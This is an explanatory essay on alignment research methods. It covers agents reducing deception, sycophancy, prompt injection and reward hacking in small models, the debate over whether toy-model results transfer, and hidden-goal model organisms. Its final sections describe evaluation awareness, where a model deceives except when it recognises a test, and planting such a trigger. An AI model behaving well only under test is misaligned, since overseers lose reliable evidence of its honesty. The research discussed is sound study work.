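A study published that August followed much of this advice, although it did not involve weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in documents (*prompt injection*).

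For each failure, five agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Each score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. The agents aimed to maximize the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. The best methods' geometric means ranged from 26 percent when the failure was agreeing with users to 96 percent when it was exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

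The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested a model while it used software tools, which the agents' benchmarks did not cover. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored highest on the agents' benchmarks beat the untrained model.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods in conversations run by an auditing tool, Petri. In a Petri audit, one language model invents new situations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and a judge model rates the worst response. The researchers did not use Petri to select methods in this part of the study, so a lucky benchmark score alone could not produce a good audit result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

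They also repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the hidden benchmarks remained. The largest jump, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion, was also between different model families.

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the agents tried to improve | PGR on one chat task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
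| Tests on other tasks | Mathematics and coding | One hidden benchmark per failure, plus audits |
| Tests on other models | One method on one production model | One larger model per failure |
| Result on other models | No significant gain | Improvement on all ten hidden benchmarks |

The August design tests transfer better because it checks different kinds of change separately. If a method had worked on the hidden benchmark but failed on a larger model, the researchers would have known to look for a problem with the model or its size.

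Chen and colleagues also tested whether using several benchmarks made a difference. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the distance on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 percent on two benchmarks the team had not seen. They repeated the comparison with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero. A high score on one benchmark was therefore almost no evidence of a general improvement.

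Some hidden tests were less demanding than others. The power-seeking test, for instance, used new games from a benchmark the agents had already encountered. The check for lost abilities was also loose, since it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

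Even the larger models in these tests were small compared with leading commercial ones, so the study did not repeat the step that had failed in April. It also included an experiment on a production-grade model, with Claude Sonnet 5 creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet had developed the data on that same version of Opus and used Petri audits to guide its search. The experiment shows that automated search can improve a large model's audit scores, but it does not test whether a method found on small models would do so.

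## How alignment researchers disagree about toy evidence

Few researchers can try a method on a production model, as Anthropic did. The rest have to decide how much weight to give a result on a small model. They disagree largely about the chance that a mechanism at work in the toy is also at work in the target (0.30 in the earlier worked example). Some think this chance is so low for alignment that they have largely given up on toy experiments, while others look for ways to raise it or measure it.

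### A theory of averages

Simon and colleagues, who argued in April 2026 that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, are among the optimists. They point out that researchers know a network's training rule exactly and can record every weight and activation. In their view the obstacle is complexity, which physicists learned to deal with by first solving simple systems such as the hydrogen atom. They expect deep linear networks and other solvable cases to provide the same kind of intuition.

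One objection is that such theories are very far from explaining a language model. According to *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about their paper, Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" may still explain parts of a model's behaviour at different scales. They also argue that theory is already useful and can supply concepts for analysing large models.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to be "humble", meaning that it should include an account of where it breaks down. They expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. This weakens one of the best reasons for running toy experiments, that a mismatch can rule out a bad theory with little effort. In the worked example, a mismatch had a probability of about 0.18 if the transfer claim was true and 0.57 if it was false, so it cut the odds on transfer by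 about two thirds. If the first probability were 0.40, because theories that are right about large networks often fail in toys, the same mismatch would cut the odds by only about 30 percent. Theorists therefore need to say where they expect failure before anyone runs the experiment, or they can dismiss every mismatch as a special case.

Simon and colleagues would accept quantitative predictions as evidence of transfer if simple, repeatable measurements confirmed them. Such measurements are often easy to get, because developers already record quantities such as loss in every training run. But the theory mainly concerns averages, and alignment researchers often worry about rare events. A model that sabotages one answer in 100,000 has almost the same average loss as one that never does.

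### A reviewer changes his mind

In *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), who co-wrote the modular addition paper with Nanda, thought Simon and colleagues had made a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. He said theorists had mostly explained results that were already known. He made an exception for μP, but noted that researchers can also derive such rules from experiments or simple toy models. After talking to deep learning engineers, he reported that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. He also pointed out that the theory isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one.

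In the comments, Chan argued that toy models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory. At least one leading developer uses variants of the sparse autoencoder, a technique derived from these toy models, in production. This shows that a toy model can be useful, which is a weaker claim than that its results hold in language models. A sparse autoencoder can find meaningful directions in a language model even if those directions don't form the neat shapes found in the toy, and measurements by Borobia and colleagues suggest that they don't.

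Three days after the review, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the neural tangent kernel, which he considered a beautiful but wrong account of how networks learn, and he had attributed μP to Greg Yang's genius. After talking to colleagues and reading older papers, he learned that Yang had built on a Google Brain team's calculations of how signals travel through a network with random weights.

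The simplest version of that calculation shows why it was useful. Suppose each neuron in a very wide ReLU network takes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, using random weights with variance *v*/*n*. ReLU sets about half the sums in each layer to zero, so the mean square of the sums is multiplied by *v*/2 from one layer to the next. If *v* is 2, the mean square stays the same. After 50 layers, it falls to 0.5 percent of its original value if *v* is 1.8 and grows 117-fold if *v* is 2.2.

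Developers give real networks random weights before training, so the assumption of random weights is true of those networks at that point. The main idealization is infinite width. Theoretical results transfer much more easily when people can make the real system satisfy the theory's conditions, as they could with the FCC's auctions.

Chan now credits the field with at least one tradition that has made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. He already knew that μP worked, so his change of mind came from its history rather than from a new experiment. If μP had depended on one brilliant person, its success would be weak evidence about the next theory, but a productive tradition may succeed again. That seems a fair reason to update modestly, because the tradition still has only one clear practical success, and Kosson and colleagues found that μP's assumptions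 hold only briefly during training.

He still doubts that anyone has a theory of why networks generalize or which features they learn, and he does not expect μP to be the main way theory helps with safety. He judges theory by its practical success, which is hard to fake but takes time to appear. The Google Brain team's first papers on signals appeared in 2016 and μP in 2021, so someone applying this standard in between could have dismissed the work that led to μP.

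### Changing one thing at a time

Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) offers a way to measure transfer from toy models to real ones. Liu, who also worked on the superposition theory of scaling laws, starts from the common criticism that a toy model's result may fail in a real model, and that even if it holds there, "it may work for entirely different reasons".

Liu separates the network from the data because researchers can simplify either one independently, which gives four combinations. Much of machine-learning theory concerns simple networks trained on simple data. Some researchers train realistic language models on simple, controlled tasks, and others fit simple networks to complex data to find out how the data are structured. He calls all three kinds of study toy models. The fourth combination, a complex network trained on complex data, is mainstream AI.

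Liu's answer to the criticism is to build a path from the toy to the real model, changing one feature at a time. If the toy is well understood and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path, and that is the place to study. In an example from his own supervision, a *diffusion model*, which generates images by removing noise step by step, did something interesting when trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a small network and two-dimensional data but could not tell whether the cause was the same, and the measurement that worked in the toy did not work in the real model. Liu suggested keeping a realistic network, such as a U-Net (an image-processing design), and training it on only ten images, one per class.

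The table extends his example into a full path. Liu describes steps 1, 3 and 5, and the other two make each change smaller.

| Step | Network | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and plain | Points in two dimensions |
| 2 | Small and plain | Ten images |
| 3 | U-Net | Ten images |
| 4 | U-Net | 1,000 images |
| 5 | U-Net | All 50,000 training images |

If the student's measurement works at steps 1 and 2 but fails at step 3, only the network has changed, so the student can look for the responsible part by adding the U-Net's components to the small network one by one. If the measurement instead fails between steps 3 and 5, the cause is the amount of data. A diffusion model trained on ten images tends to reproduce them, while one trained on many thousands mostly generates new ones, so the student should check whether the measurement was only detecting memorization.

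A measurement that works at all five steps is much better evidence of transfer than a match at step 1. It still has to measure the mechanism and not just its effect, because an effect can persist while its cause changes. For example, circles appear both in networks that use the clock algorithm and in networks that use the pizza algorithm.

A single path can also miss interactions between changes. It would have covered only five of the 16 combinations that Kalra and Barkeshli tested, and making the changes in a different order might have led researchers to blame a different one.

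The main cost is running the real system in the last step, which is easy for CIFAR-10 and very expensive for a leading language model. But skipping the intermediate steps has a drawback too, as Anthropic's inconclusive trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

Liu expects the step from simple to complex networks to be "almost trivial" once researchers understand the components, and the step to complex data to be the hardest. One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* similarly argued that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain leading models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. Chan was not persuaded, because researchers had shown in 2016 that networks can memorize random labels, which already implied that a theory of generalization must account for what the network is asked to learn. He also saw no particular reason to think that a theory of data would be more useful in practice.

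### Looking for the toy's pattern in a real model

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes going straight from the toy to a modern model. Researchers start with an idea, usually from a simplified setting, and work out a *signature*, a pattern that should appear in a complex model if the idea is right. They then design an experiment to detect the pattern, including a *negative control*, a case where the idea predicts that the pattern should be absent.

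He thinks theories are true only in limited circumstances, and he wants experiments to be independent enough of theory to establish a phenomenon whichever theory turns out to explain it. One of his examples is neural tangent kernel theory, which predicts that early in training a real network's predictions should follow those of its linear approximation, more closely in wider networks, and then drift away as the network's features change. A 2019 study by Lee and colleagues found this in image classifiers. But the theory greatly overestimates how much data ordinary networks need, so it applies to real networks for some purposes but not others. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) takes a related standard from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that a theory's consequences should extend beyond what it was designed to explain.

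Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates the method with a hypothetical study. In it, analysis of a single attention layer suggests that longer inputs pull the layer more strongly towards their dominant topic. If language models behave the same way, their output should resemble the prompt more as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens. In the imagined results, three transformers show this trend and a simple recurrent network, which has no attention, does not.

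The example also shows how a signature can mislead. A longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so any good language model should stay closer to that topic, with or without attention. The simple recurrent network may lack the trend only because it is a poor language model. A recurrent model that predicts text as well as the transformers do would be a far better control.

This approach is inexpensive because the study uses models whose weights anyone can download. Diaz-Rodriguez objects to reviewers who demand the newest and largest models, because this excludes researchers without money and often reveals nothing more about the mechanism. He is right if the claim is only about models like those tested, but finding out whether a mechanism survives in much larger models requires testing at larger scale.

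### Working on large models directly

A more sceptical view appeared in the comments on the 2022 post in which Nanda first described how a network does modular addition. One reader asked whether handcrafted mathematical functions could make alignment techniques easier to test. Researchers might train a network to compute different functions on different sets of numbers, then compare how training methods affected its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that small models lack important features of the problem, such as the ability to understand what alignment is, so success on an algorithmic task would be "v weak evidence" that a technique works on a real task. The reader agreed, but wondered how much researchers could learn from better-designed tasks.

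In a later review of his own work, Nanda took a similar position. He was proud of having shown that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, but thought people overrated the particular algorithm. The techniques were specific to modular addition, and he saw little value in further proof that such analysis is possible. He considered language models, even small ones, decent stand-ins for the advanced AI he ultimately wanted to understand, but he didn't think the same of algorithmic models unless they were designed to capture an important property of real models.

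Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by the approach's progress, including that of its own work. His co-authors included Bilal Chughtai, who had led the work on networks that learn group operations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also argues that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which often involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach.

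The team now chooses a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a *proxy task* that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. One such task is discovering the hidden goal of a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Another is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team looks for success on such tasks in today's models as its evidence. This requires access to capable models, and a success is harder to explain than in a toy model because there are many more possible causes in a large one.

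However, researchers who plant a hidden goal as a proxy task know that it exists and roughly what it is, much as the designer of a toy experiment knows that the theory's assumptions hold. Using a large model makes the network more realistic, but a method that finds planted goals may still miss one that arose by accident. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, warns that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it represents. The automated search that reached a PGR of 0.97 on one chat task gives that worry some support.

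A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a different objection, that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. This is a good argument for letting some people study toy models out of curiosity, but it gives no reason to trust a particular toy result as a guide to large models.

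### Traits that small models may lack

Some behaviour that worries alignment researchers may not occur in small models. One example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A network that only adds numbers cannot represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, and a very small language model may not be able to either.

Suppose a large model deceives users in 20 percent of test conversations, and new training lowers the rate to 2 percent. The training may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught the model to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and deceives as often as before in the other 10 percent, the overall rate is also 2 percent (0.1 × 20 percent). Both explanations predict the same score, but under the second, users would see little or no improvement.

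The second explanation can't apply to a small model that can't recognize tests. If the same training lowers that model's rate from 20 to 2 percent, this is good evidence that the model has become more honest. But it is weak evidence of how a model with evaluation awareness would respond, because the small model could not have learned to treat tests differently.

Researchers can try to separate the explanations by using *activation steering*, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in the large model's internal activity. If they suppress the pattern linked to recognizing tests, a model that has become more honest should stay near 2 percent, while one that behaves well only in tests should return towards 20 percent. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites an evaluation-awareness result from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where such simple tools brought out behaviour that elaborate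 methods miss. Steering might also raise the rate just by disrupting the model, so researchers should compare its effect with that of random changes of the same strength.

Liu's method is less helpful here, because researchers following a path can't see how a trait affects a technique until they reach a model that has the trait. Nanda thinks grokking hints that networks learn individual circuits suddenly, though he wants much more evidence from real models. If evaluation awareness also appears suddenly, tests on a slightly smaller model may give no warning.

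Researchers could instead plant test awareness in a small language model, for instance by training it to behave differently whenever a certain phrase marks a conversation as a test. They would then know exactly when the model recognizes a test, and could check whether a technique improves its behaviour when the phrase is absent. But a large model may rely on many subtle cues that nobody has listed, rather than one the researchers chose. To learn whether the technique also works then, someone would have to try it on a model that developed test awareness on its own.
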